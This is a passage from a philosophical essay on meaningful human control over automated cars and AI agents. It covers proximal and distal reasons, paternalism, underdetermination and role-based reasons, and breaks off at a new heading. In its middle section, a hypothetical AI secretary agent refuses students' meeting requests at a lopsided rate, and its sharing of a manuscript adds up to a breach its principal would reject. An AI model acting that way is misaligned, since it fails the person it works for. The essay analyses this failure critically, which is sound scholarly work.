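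Kozlovski objects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity values need a common unit if they are meant to settle which reason should prevail, and that there may be no such unit for something like justice. Without one, several responses would be acceptable, and no calculation could show that one of them was correct.

This may happen more often with distal reasons, because careers and values leave more open than braking does, though Kozlovski does not claim that it does. But Kozlovski also discusses an AI meal planner choosing between a banana and a pear, so narrow choices can have the same problem.

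### Failures that ordinary use hides

On most journeys, a driver's proximal and distal reasons favour the same movement. She brakes at a red light because she intends to stop there, and stopping also keeps her safe. A car that responds only to her pedals behaves the same as one that also responds to her wish to arrive safely, until the two reasons conflict.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a driver whose intentions conflict. He has not touched the controls for a long time, so he evidently intends to leave the driving to the car, but he also intends to arrive safely. If the car fails to detect an obstacle while he is not watching the road, it cannot fulfil both intentions by driving on. It could fulfil both only by detecting that he was not ready to take over, then slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. The Tesla in a fatal crash in 2016 could not detect this conflict.

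A long run of successful journeys is therefore weak evidence that a car tracks distal reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two reasons conflict on one journey in 1,000 and that the car fails every time they do. A tester who runs 500 journeys has a 61% chance of seeing no failure (0.999 to the power of 500). By contrast, a driver would notice a disconnected brake pedal on the first drive.

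Hidden failures explain why designers may not notice, and so may not correct, a system's failure to track distal reasons, but not why the system fails in the first place. They also make it hard to judge how often a system fails, because the number of failures depends on how often conflicts arise, which depends on the roads and the drivers as much as on the car. For example, a car that did not respond at all to its driver's wish for safety could have a perfect record on an empty motorway.

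### Training and conversation

People often delegate work to other people without listing everything they care about. Baum and colleagues refer to the management writer Peter Drucker, who held that a manager should set goals and limits beforehand, leave the subordinate to do the work, and assess the results afterwards. This is possible because professional training and work in the organisation have already taught the subordinate much of what the manager wants. If the subordinate gets something wrong, the manager can talk to him and judge from his answers whether he sees why it matters.

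Baum and colleagues argue that people pass distal reasons to each other in these ways, none of which works reliably with an AI agent. An agent has not grown into a profession and has no tacit knowledge of the organisation. Its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, can explain what she wants but has no guarantee that this will change how the agent tends to behave.

Economists assume that an employee has interests of his own, so their theory of delegation deals mainly with how his employer can align them with hers through incentives. Baum and colleagues do not make this assumption about AI agents. They think an agent with no competing interests may still depart from its principal's wishes because of dispositions it acquired in training or developed later.

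The contrast between people and machines is smaller for agents built on language models. These agents learn from a huge amount of human writing, including much about how secretaries and doctors ought to behave, and they can explain why confidentiality matters. But general knowledge of a profession does not include what a particular research group expects, and an agent that can explain a norm well may still break it. *NormAct* found that general norms helped less than information about the scene, which fits this view.

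A new employee is in a similar position. In his first week, he knows the general norms of his profession but not which visitors his manager always makes time for, and he may well turn one of them away. He will probably learn from the manager's reaction and do better the next week. New employees therefore lack training and conversation too, but an agent that does not learn from its principal's reactions could keep making such mistakes indefinitely. This explanation also fits office work better than driving, since anyone can know that a driver wants to arrive safely without having worked for her.

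### The secretary agent

The last proposed cause is that individually sound steps can add up to a bad overall result. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She has told it nothing about how to treat students. The figures in this table, for one week of meeting requests, are invented because Baum and colleagues give none.

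| Requests from | Received | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 33% |

Each refusal has a good local reason, such as a slot already taken or a minor topic. The agent has no rule against students, but they tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators already have the best slots. As a result, students received 70% of the refusals despite sending a third of the requests. The principal considers supervising students a central part of her job, and she would reject this result if she saw it.

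The counterfactual test shows that the principal's commitment to supervision makes no difference to what the agent does. If a student had asked for a free slot, the agent would have accepted, so it tracks that proximal reason. But if the principal had cared nothing about supervision, the agent would have refused the same 14 students, so it does not track her distal reason. The lopsided figures result from this failure, but the failure would still be present in a week when the students happened to write early and got nearly all their meetings.

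It is hard to say which of the 14 students the agent was wrong to refuse. Suppose the principal has room for 40 meetings and would have been content if the agent had refused students and others at about the same rate. The agent should then have refused seven students and 13 others. It could have accepted any seven of the 14 students it refused, which gives 3,432 possible selections, and the principal's commitment to supervision may not favour one selection over another. Someone who checked the refusals one at a time could reasonably approve them all.

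Checking every refusal would also defeat the purpose of having the agent. A periodic review would reveal the pattern, but only after some students had gone without supervision. Baum and colleagues want the principal to start by giving the agent a written "normative agenda" that states her commitments and limits.

In a second example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to people who ask for it. Each recipient is a peer, and the manuscript is relevant to each conversation, but after half a dozen emails confidential work is circulating widely. It is less clear in this example that each step is sound. If the group's norm is that nobody outside may see unpublished work, the agent broke it with the first email, and a check on each email would have caught the mistake. The fault lies in the total amount of sharing only if the norm allows some sharing with trusted colleagues. Baum and colleagues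 interpret the example in this second way.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines the same pattern, in which every action is safe in its immediate context but the whole sequence has an unsafe outcome. Whether a step counts as sound therefore depends on how much context the assessor considers. If the agent had kept a running count of its refusals, the tenth refusal of a student might not have looked defensible. Such a count is easy to program, but it is harder to know that students are the group to count, which is again the problem of unstated reasons.

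The secretary agent example is a good argument that proximal and distal tracking are independent, because the case is coherent and the agent responds well to every local reason. It also plausibly explains why distal tracking might be harder for agents that take many small steps. It cannot show how often such failures happen, because the week it describes is hypothetical.

### Trains and taxis

A system can also serve a person's distal reasons without responding to her proximal ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that passengers on a train or bus cannot choose its speed or route. If a passenger suddenly wants the train to slow down so that she can look at a castle, it will not, but it may still get her to work on time, which is her distal reason for taking it.

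A system can therefore track a person's proximal reasons without tracking her distal ones, and it can serve her distal reasons without tracking her proximal ones. Because this independence runs in both directions, it is not in itself an asymmetry. Anyone who calls the relation asymmetric must also be claiming that distal tracking is harder or fails more often.

One could object that the train serves the passenger's plan without tracking it. If she decides halfway to visit her sister in another town instead, the train will continue to its original destination. Her plan made a difference earlier, when she chose which train to board. So the system that responds to her plan is the railway as a whole, including its passengers, and it can respond only to plans that fit the timetable. A taxi is a better example of distal tracking, because its passenger can change the destination on the way. But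 a taxi driver will usually also turn left if the passenger asks, so a taxi is a worse example of a vehicle that ignores proximal reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could also reply that the passenger's plan still works through the proximal reasons of the train driver, who intends to brake for the next station. The example shows that her plan does not depend on her own proximal intentions, but not that a plan can take effect without anybody's. A driverless train would be a stronger case, since perhaps nobody intends to brake at a particular moment.

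Tracking distal reasons becomes difficult when a machine has to carry out a wide range of plans in an open environment, without fixed tracks or a human driver. Railways could get passengers to their destinations long before computers existed because they removed most of the variables that make driving hard. A train runs on fixed tracks, under signals and a timetable, and carries people only between stations. A taxi can go almost anywhere, but it has a human driver, who doesn't need to be told that the passenger wants to survive the journey and who wants to survive it too. Giving automated cars their own lanes would make their situation more like a train's.

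How this affects the claim about frequency depends on how one counts failures. A train passenger gives the train no commands about speed or steering, so it can never disobey one, but every late arrival counts as a failure of her plan. Counted this way, all of a train's failures are failures to track distal reasons, because nobody expects it to respond to a passenger's proximal ones.

In a car, the method of counting can even change whether proximal or distal failures appear more common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a driver gives 2,000 steering and braking commands on each journey and the car fails to carry out one command in 100,000. Her plan to arrive safely and on time fails on one journey in 1,000. A given plan is then 100 times as likely to fail as a given command. But about 2% of journeys include at least one failed command and only 0.1% end in a failed plan, so journeys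 with a proximal failure are about 20 times as common as those with a distal failure. Neither comparison accounts for severity, since most of the failed commands might be harmless and one of the failed plans might be a fatal crash.

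## Thought experiments about conflicting reasons

Even a car that responded to both its driver's commands and her wish to arrive safely would need some way to act when the two conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple algorithm that uses only the order of reasons on their proximity scale. It has two rules:

1. Set aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

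They offer this as an example of what an engineer with suitable technology could do, and illustrate it with two stories. Readers can use the stories to check what the rules imply and whether anyone would want the result, but invented stories cannot show that such a car would work.

### Lucy and John

Lucy is driving home in dense fog on a winter night. Her expensive car has an autopilot, but she is wary of technology and prefers to steer. Near a dark alley the car beeps, cuts its engine and swerves gently around a wreck she has not seen. She then pulls over in a safe spot to find out what happened.

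Until the car reaches the wreck, Lucy's intention to drive straight on fits her plan to get home safely. The intention is her most proximal reason and conflicts with no more distal one, so the car follows her steering. At the wreck, driving straight on would cause a crash, so the intention conflicts with the plan. The car then disregards the intention and acts on the plan by swerving. Once the car has passed the wreck, the conflict is over and Lucy can steer again.

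John, who lives nearby, is going home at about the same time, listening to jazz while the autopilot drives. The car steers slowly around the wreck and begins to pull over. John knows he has a duty to stop and offer help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The wheel goes loose and the pedals stop working. The car parks itself with its hazard lights on, and a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help while the car calls the emergency services.

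Pressing the accelerator fits John's plan to go home, but the action and the plan both conflict with the duty to rescue. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place this duty closer to the distal end of the scale because it is more general and further away in time. John's intention and his plan are both eliminated, leaving the duty as the only remaining reason.

| Situation | Most proximal reason | More distal reason it conflicts with | Reason the car acts on |
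|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy before the wreck | Drive straight on | None | Drive straight on |
| Lucy at the wreck | Drive straight on | Her plan to get home safely | Her plan to get home safely |
| John after the wreck | Press the accelerator | The duty to rescue | The duty to rescue |

### What counts as a conflict

If the autopilot is safer than a human driver in fog, Lucy's wish to steer puts her plan to get home safely at some risk even before the wreck appears. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that permanent automation might sometimes be safer, but they say this matters only if somebody, such as a government that has banned manual driving, has a more distal reason against it. But if a higher risk is enough for a conflict, Lucy's own plan is a more distal reason against manual driving.

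Suppose, using invented figures, that Lucy has a 1 in 2,000 chance of crashing if she steers. She may drive if the car treats only risks above 1 in 1,000 as a conflict with her plan, but not if the limit is 1 in 10,000. Her reasons are the same distance apart in both cases, so somebody has to choose the limit on other grounds.

The algorithm also makes it hard for a driver to change her mind. A driver who is due home at six may brake to look at a sunset. Her intention to stop conflicts with her plan, so a car that applied the rules strictly would ignore the pedal. One could reply that she has revised her plan, which removes the conflict. But the car would then have to distinguish a driver who has changed her plan from one who is about to defeat it by mistake. This is easy in Lucy's case, because hardly anyone decides to drive into a wreck, but it would often be harder.

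A more technical problem arises when a reason is overridden by another reason that is itself overridden. Suppose John does want to help and brakes to stop at a particular spot, although he still plans to be home by midnight and stopping will make him late. The car ignores his braking because it conflicts with the plan, but it also ignores the plan because it conflicts with the duty to rescue. The car will still stop because of the duty, but it will choose the spot itself.

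An engineer could fix this by starting with the most distal reason and keeping each nearer one only if it fits with those already kept. The engineer would keep the duty, drop the plan, and keep John's braking because it fits with the duty. The original stories would end as before.

### The child and the solid line

Drivers sometimes have good reason to break a traffic rule. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) gives the example of swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision. Suppose a child runs into the road, the other lane is empty, and crossing the line is the only way to avoid hitting her. Almost everyone would want the car to cross it.

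Whether the algorithm gives this result depends on how we describe the reasons. If the reason to swerve is to avoid hitting this child now, it is narrow and immediate, and so proximal. The rule against crossing the line is more distal, because it is a norm that has applied to everyone for years. The algorithm therefore discards the reason to swerve, and the car stays in its lane and hits the child. If the reason to swerve is instead respect for human life, it is a value at the distal end of the scale, beyond any traffic rule. The algorithm then discards the rule, and the car swerves.

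Both descriptions of the reason to swerve are accurate, and the proximity scale gives no grounds for preferring one. Always using the broadest description would not help, because the rule about the line can also be described as respect for the law, or for the lives the line protects. Even a parking restriction would then be at the far end of the scale.

The traffic rule can also be stated with its exceptions. As Mecacci and colleagues explain, a driver may break a rule if there is no reasonable legal way to avoid a substantial risk and the violation is no more serious than it has to be. She must also be able and willing to justify it to a public authority such as a court. If these exceptions are part of the rule, swerving to miss the child does not conflict with it. But to apply them, the car has to compare the seriousness of the violation with that of the danger. This is a comparison of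 importance, which the car cannot make just by knowing how distant each reason is. Mecacci and colleagues doubt that cars in the foreseeable future will be able to judge when breaking a rule is justified, though they allow that advances in AI could change this.

The same paper proposes a different rule for a zebra crossing. The rule ranks pedestrians lowest, then the people in vehicles, the vehicles' designers and, at the top, the road authority. The system responds to the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of all the groups above it. Normally, cars stop for a pedestrian, and the system takes control from a driver who refuses to stop. If a pedestrian stands in the road just to hold up traffic, the driver gets priority and may honk or steer around him, but the system still prevents the car from hitting him.

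Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to what happens at the crossing, but Mecacci and colleagues rank them differently because pedestrians are more vulnerable. They call this ranking a "normative decision" that no measure of proximity reflects. Their later rule therefore includes a judgement of importance that the two-rule algorithm lacked.

Baum and colleagues treat reasons as defaults that further facts can defeat, rather than giving them a fixed ranking by distance. For example, a researcher's AI agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Similarly, a car could keep to its lane by default and leave it when a child is in the way, however distal either reason is. Somebody still has to decide which facts defeat which defaults. Because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another,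 Baum and colleagues want people to revise the defaults as new cases arise. Such revision suits an agent that handles correspondence better than it suits a car, because the first unforeseen case on the road may be fatal.

### Whether the car has to understand reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer the objection that machines cannot recognise reasons by saying that other people or good design can make up for this. This answer works well for Lucy. Her car only has to detect an obstacle and steer around it, because its engineers already knew that drivers do not want to hit things.

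John's car has a harder task because it must distinguish a recent crash from an abandoned vehicle. It should also consider whether anyone may be hurt, whether an ambulance has already arrived and whether John can stop safely. Engineers can prepare for some combinations of these facts but not all. The objection has less force than it had in 2019 because AI models can now interpret both images and text, though a model could still describe a crash correctly and drive past it. *CARE Drive* (2026) provides a framework for evaluating whether the driving decisions of such models respond to human reasons.

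### Paternalism

Paternalism is interference with a person, against her wishes, for her own good. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that their algorithm favours safety over individual freedom and flexibility, and point out that other algorithms could put some proximal reasons first and give users more control. However, simply reversing the order would not be enough, because it would let John drive home but also make Lucy's car follow her steering into the wreck.

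The interference with Lucy is relatively easy to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "soft" paternalism permits interference only to determine whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back. Similarly, Lucy does not know about the wreck, and there may be no time to explain. Once she is past it, the car lets her steer again, as a soft paternalist would want.

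*Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024) goes further and suggests that keeping a machine under meaningful human control may require ignoring or overriding a person's attempt to operate it. This is plausible in Lucy's case, because the swerve carries out her own plan.

It is less plausible for John, who knows about both the wreck and his duty. His car restricts his freedom by forcing him to stop, though this is not strictly paternalism, because it is for the victims' sake rather than his own. Mecacci and colleagues discuss similar worries about speed limiters and devices that stop drunk people from starting a car, since these may take away a driver's choice about whether to obey the law.

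A defender of John's car could say that he has no right to leave injured people without help, and that many countries already punish drivers who do. But those laws punish drivers only afterwards, so John could still choose to leave, which he cannot do once his steering wheel is disconnected. It is also unclear how much an unwilling helper could do once the car has called an ambulance. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily advocating cars that put the victims' interests first. They claim only that a car under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its driver and some of other people, as moral and legal norms express them.

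The algorithm treats the two cases alike, because in both a more distal reason overrides a more proximal one. But Lucy's own plan overrides her steering, while a duty that John would rather ignore overrides everything he wants to do that night. This difference matters a great deal to whether the interference is acceptable, and how distal a reason is does not alone capture it.

### The gambler

Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who orders his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. But it seems sensible for a car to refuse an order to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge.

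Kozlovski presents these cases as a problem for Veluwenkamp (2022), who argues that a system should track what really counts in favour of an action, even if something else motivates the user. A car that did so might refuse both requests. The two-rule algorithm could have the same effect. A parent's duty to provide for a child is broader than a plan for one evening and lasts for years, so if the car takes the duty into account, it rules out the trip to the casino.

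In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person's judgement is mistaken by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, or only by someone else's. If the gambler wants to quit and has asked for help, refusing the trip would apply his own standards, much as Lucy's car acts on her plan. If he sees nothing wrong with the trip, refusing would impose standards he rejects. A car given only an address cannot determine which is true. The child's interests complicate the case further, because protecting them is not paternalism towards the gambler, though few people would expect a taxi driver to ask about the college fund before setting off.

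### Fixing the relevant reasons in advance

Kozlovski discusses a partial solution from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. Engineers already define an "operational design domain" for automated cars, meaning the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which the automation is meant to work. Outside these conditions, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose extending this to a moral operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought to do. They give the example of a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used only for jobs like driving in nails. For a car, the relevant moral reasons might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence.

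Kozlovski suggests that such a domain could keep cars off lawns except in emergencies, and could exclude assessing why a passenger chose a destination. The car would not drive over the flower bed but would take the gambler to the casino. In John's case, the result would depend on whether the designers had included the duty to rescue.

However, even these limits would need exceptions. A car that never considered the reasons for a journey would drive a man to the house of somebody he had just threatened to kill. A car that may leave the road only in an emergency must be able to recognise one.

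Some limits are easy to enforce. Geofencing can keep a vehicle out of a particular area, and some aircraft block commands that would take them beyond their safe limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce, because nobody can quantify the relevant considerations and people disagree about them, so the boundaries will remain blurred. They want humans rather than AI to decide when a system should depart from those boundaries, and to be able to decide that a context is unsuitable for AI. People can make such decisions when they design a car or choose where to allow it, but there is no time to consult anyone when a child runs into the road.

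### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even if a system considers only a limited set of reasons, those reasons may not favour a single action. Kozlovski calls this problem reasons underdetermination. It follows from what Joseph Raz called the "basic belief", that people usually have several options, each of which they could reasonably choose or reject.

Kozlovski's main example is a mutiny. Soldiers rebel because of unpaid wages, poor conditions or an extended term of service, and their commander has to respond. Commanders have negotiated with mutineers, punished them harshly and even executed them. The right response depends on what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, among other things. The commander also has to balance justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd for software to give each consideration a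 precise weight and calculate the best response. More information or computing power would not help, because several responses are valid and none is best.

The two-rule algorithm would not help the commander either. Deterrence and reconciliation are both broad aims concerning the unit's future. If neither is more distal, neither removes the other, and the algorithm cannot choose between them. An engineer could force a result by ranking one as slightly more distal, but that would not show that the reasons favoured it.

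Tiebosch's account of the scale suggests a reply to Kozlovski's objection that proximity values need a common unit. The scale only compares reasons, so it needs no precise numbers. This is correct for the algorithm, since its rules use only the order of the reasons. Kozlovski also accepts that some comparisons need no unit. For example, an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas, even though nobody can measure justice.

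But the case of the solid line shows that ranking reasons by distance does not rank them by importance. The reply therefore answers the objection about units but not the more general one. The commander could not use even a complete ranking by distance to decide whether to negotiate or punish.

How much this matters depends on the decision. If two routes home are equally safe and the passenger has no preference, the car can take either and still respond to her reasons. But the commander's choice may lead to deaths, and the soldiers and their families can reasonably ask him to justify it.

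Kozlovski mentions two ways to choose when reasons don't settle the matter, without claiming that either would solve the problem for human control. One assumes that the standard of comparison is vague. "Balder", for example, could mean having fewer hairs or a larger bare patch, and choosing one meaning determines who is balder. An army could similarly decide in advance that the best response to a mutiny is the one with the fewest deaths.

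The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that when reasons do not settle the choice between two options, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason for it. A commander who committed himself to reconciliation would then have more reason to negotiate. Software could in principle track that commitment, but it could not make it for him. If the software picked an option and he merely approved it, the choice would hardly be his own. Kozlovski notes a proposal that AI systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but the systems would be of limited use if these cases are common.

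Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe which reasons a system should track as "a normative question on which reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree". Kozlovski thinks this comes close to Raz's view, though disagreement and underdetermination can occur separately. Two legislators may disagree about John's car even if one of them is right, and a commander's reasons may leave the choice open even if nobody disagrees with him.

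Baum and colleagues also think that people in comparable positions who reason carefully and in good faith may give their AI agents different instructions, so others should be able to challenge those instructions. Governments may disagree too. If one country requires drivers to stop and help while its neighbour does not, the same car running the same two rules could force John to stop on one side of the border and let him drive home on the other.

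## Which reasons count, and whose they are

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count both Lucy's plan to get home safely and John's duty to rescue as reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that intentions, plans, values, goals and norms are "strictly speaking not reasons at all". The reason to steer right is whatever makes steering right sensible, for example that the exit for home is on that side, rather than the intention to steer right.

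This matters in practice because engineers have to know what a car should respond to. People sometimes intend things that do not serve their goals, or make plans that go against their reasons. A car that responded only to the intention or plan would then carry out the mistake.

### What moves people and what counts in favour

A motivating reason is something a person believes counts in favour of an action, and for which she acts. A normative reason is something that actually counts in favour of the action, whether or not she recognises it. Veluwenkamp gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason.

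Alida could also be wrong about what counts as a reason. If she took her umbrella because it is Friday the 13th, she would be right about the date but wrong to treat it as a reason. Veluwenkamp's own example, in which Alida does not realise that rain is a reason to take an umbrella, fits less well because it is the reverse case, where a normative reason fails to move her.

Veluwenkamp treats motivating reasons as mental states and normative reasons as facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes another influential view, on which the same reason can be both motivating and normative. For example, a chancellor might introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, which may also be a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, but that is not a reason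 for her, as chancellor, to introduce it.

Which view is right hardly matters for testing a machine, because a tester can change the driver's beliefs and the road separately. A car that tracks her motivating reasons responds to a change in her beliefs, and a car that tracks normative reasons responds to a change in the road.

### Four kinds of reason on one journey

Veluwenkamp argues that both motivating and normative reasons occur at every distance from the action. Proximal reasons can seem to be the motivating ones and distal reasons the normative ones, because drivers form intentions to steer and governments set speed limits. But a driver may steer right both because she believes this is a good way to leave the motorway and because she believes it will ultimately help her do well at work, and she could be wrong about either.

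Suppose stopped cars are blocking the slip road just beyond a bend, and the driver's grandmother has fallen ill and is in hospital in another town. The driver knows neither fact.

| | Proximal | Distal |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating | She believes the next exit is hers, so she steers right. | She believes an early night will help her at work, so she is going home. |
| Normative | Stationary cars are blocking the slip road, which counts against taking it at this speed. | Her grandmother is in hospital, which counts in favour of going there instead. |

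Nearly everyone would want the car to respond to the queue. The grandmother is a harder case. If the car read the driver's messages and set off for the hospital without asking, it would be responding to a good reason, but few people would say the driver was in control. It would be better for the car to tell the driver the news and let her decide, since she has time to think about the hospital, though perhaps not about the queue. Engineers who accept Veluwenkamp's view therefore still have to decide when a car should act on a fact and when it should only report it.

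### The argument from addiction

Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons as well as motivating ones, drawing on the theories of responsibility that inspired the tracking condition, including Fischer and Ravizza's. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, because she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one, and so does a person under hypnosis. If acting on such reasons were enough for control, both would be in control. But the addict cannot act on her good reasons to stop, such as the better life she would have.

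This argument works well for people but less well for machines. An addict lacks control because she cannot respond to good reasons, but a clear-headed driver who gives her car a foolish order could have responded to them and chose not to. Fischer and Ravizza would normally hold the driver responsible, since they require only that a person would respond in a broad enough range of circumstances. The argument therefore shows that somebody in the system must be able to respond to good reasons, but not that the car must do so whenever the driver fails to.

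Another difficulty is that some normative reasons are facts nobody could know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Judith Thomson's example of someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which badly burns a neighbour through an unforeseeable coincidence. Some philosophers hold that a fact affects what a person ought to do only if she knows or could know it. But for an automated car, it is unclear whose knowledge should count. Lucy could not see the wreck, but her car could detect it. If only her knowledge counted, the wreck would give no reason to swerve until she saw it. However, no engineer could build a car that tracked every fact. A reasonable compromise would be to count the facts that the car or the people responsible for it could be expected to detect.

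Some philosophers think that a person's normative reasons depend on her own motivations. Many of them mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, and Veluwenkamp points out that on this view it would still be a mistake for a system to track her actual motivations.

### When reasons belong to nobody in particular

If a system should track normative reasons, one can still ask whose they are. Veluwenkamp argues that some moral theories leave this question without an answer. He relies on a distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, where "agent" means anyone who acts. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, and Derek Parfit later supplied the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Agent-Neutral vs. Agent-Relative* explains it with two principles about phoning a friend:

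- **Agent-neutral:** for every person *p* and action *A*, if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has a reason to promote *A*.
- **Agent-relative:** for every person *p* and action *A*, if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has a reason to promote *A*.

Both principles apply to everyone, but only the agent-relative one refers to *p* in its condition. Under the agent-neutral principle, I have as much reason to phone a stranger if the call would make the stranger equally happy. Similarly, Veluwenkamp says that a reason to visit my mother is agent-relative if it holds because she is my mother, and agent-neutral if it holds because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness. Under classical utilitarianism, everyone should maximise happiness, so all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

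His argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying who is responsible.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

It follows that the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp bases the first premise on Robert Sparrow's argument that armies should not use autonomous weapons unless somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. This requires being able to find out who is responsible. Even if a weapon always chose the option with the fewest casualties, we would still need to find out who should answer for an unjust death.

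For the second premise, he quotes Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that identifying the people whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it. In an earlier paper on convoys of automated trucks, written with Calvert and Heikoop, they say that drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle fully responds to their intentions.

A car that avoids a pedestrian illustrates the third premise. If the reason to avoid her is agent-neutral, it is as much the designer's reason as the operator's. The car's response to it therefore does not show which of them is in control.

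One could object that the designer and the operator have reasons to do different things even if they share an aim. The operator can brake now, while the designer could have improved the sensors two years ago. But this distinguishes them by what each could have done, which tracing is better suited to establish than tracking, so the objection does little to restore the link between tracking and responsibility. However, the argument applies only to theories on which *all* reasons are agent-neutral. If some reasons are agent-relative, such as a reason to keep one's own promise, tracking them could still identify a particular person.

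Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

- **Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral.** This would rule out classical utilitarianism and many other forms of consequentialism.
- **Track motivating reasons.** A belief or desire always belongs to somebody, so the problem of ownership disappears. But the account could then no longer draw support from theories of individual responsibility.
- **Give up the second premise.** Tracking would show only whether a system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would identify who is responsible.

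He thinks the second premise is the most plausible one to give up. This division of labour is sensible, but it removes one of the main uses of the proximity scale. An investigator who found that a car responds to the speed limit could no longer infer that the government shares control of the car and perhaps responsibility for a crash.

### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues agree that systems should track normative reasons but want to keep the link between tracking and responsibility. They argue that a principal's distal reasons belong to her because of her roles. The head of a research group has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and a reason to keep unpublished work confidential because she is a member of her institution. Everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but they say that this norm applies to her AI agent's work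 through her role, which makes it agent-relative "by construction".

Baum and colleagues draw on the philosophers Michael Hardimon and Arthur Applbaum. *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons, 2000) quotes Hardimon's definition of a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the obligation's "normative force flows from the role". The role may be political, familial or occupational, such as citizen, sister or bus driver. Baum and colleagues take from Applbaum the idea that role-based reasons are not absolute and cannot be reduced to the personal morality of whoever holds the role.

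Simmons disagrees with Hardimon and defends a version of what Hardimon calls the standard view. In its simplest form, this view holds that institutions can morally bind people only through obligations they have freely promised or contracted to perform. This would hardly affect the head of the research group, who presumably chose her job. It matters more for someone who never agreed to her role, such as a passenger whom a car company expects to supervise the car just because she is in the front seat.

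Whether the role-based reply answers Veluwenkamp depends on what roles do. In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau argues that some roles only organise a duty people already had. A tax system, for instance, sets how much citizens must pay and so gives them a way to fulfil part of a general duty of beneficence. A utilitarian could say the same about supervision, since helping students does good and the university has put this professor in the best position to help hers. The basic reason would then still be agent-neutral, and her position would identify her as responsible. That is close to Veluwenkamp's proposal to let something other than tracking settle who is responsible.

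Other roles seem to create new duties. Moreau describes an officer who alone knows the details of a mission and whose soldiers must obey her. Because the army has given her this power over them, she has a special duty to protect them. The US Army treats the duty as non-delegable, so it remains hers even if someone else could protect them better. The duty seems to give her an agent-relative reason. If the professor's duty to her students is similar, the reply succeeds, but only by denying that all reasons are agent-neutral. A committed utilitarian would not accept that, so the reply does not make the account neutral between moral theories.

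### A disputed role

People can agree on who holds a role but disagree about what it requires. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) discusses the Chalk River nuclear reactor in Canada, which closed for maintenance in November 2007. Inspectors found that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. But the reactor produced isotopes that hospitals worldwide needed for scans and cancer treatments, and shortages soon followed.

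Linda Keen, who led the nuclear safety regulator, refused to let it reopen until workers had installed the generators. She estimated the risk of a major failure at one in 1,000, a thousand times what international standards allow. The government wanted her to take the shortage into account, but she said her commission had no authority to do so. Parliament overruled her with emergency legislation, and she accepted its right to do that. She soon lost her post, and Gary Lunn, the minister of natural resources, said she had not carried out her responsibilities.

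Russell thinks Keen was right, because some roles filter out reasons that would otherwise count. Applbaum takes the rival view that a role adds reasons but never removes any. He writes that institutions and roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be prohibited". Baum and colleagues can't easily rely on him, because if he is right, a system that tracked only the reasons that come with somebody's role would leave out reasons she still has as a person.

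Suppose Keen had used an AI agent to draft her rulings. On her view of the job, the agent should have ignored the isotope shortage; on Lunn's, it should have weighed the shortage against the risk of an accident. Either way, Keen would have been the person to ask about the ruling. The role-based reply can therefore still establish who is responsible when the role is disputed, but an engineer cannot use it to decide which reasons the agent should track.

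### More than one principal

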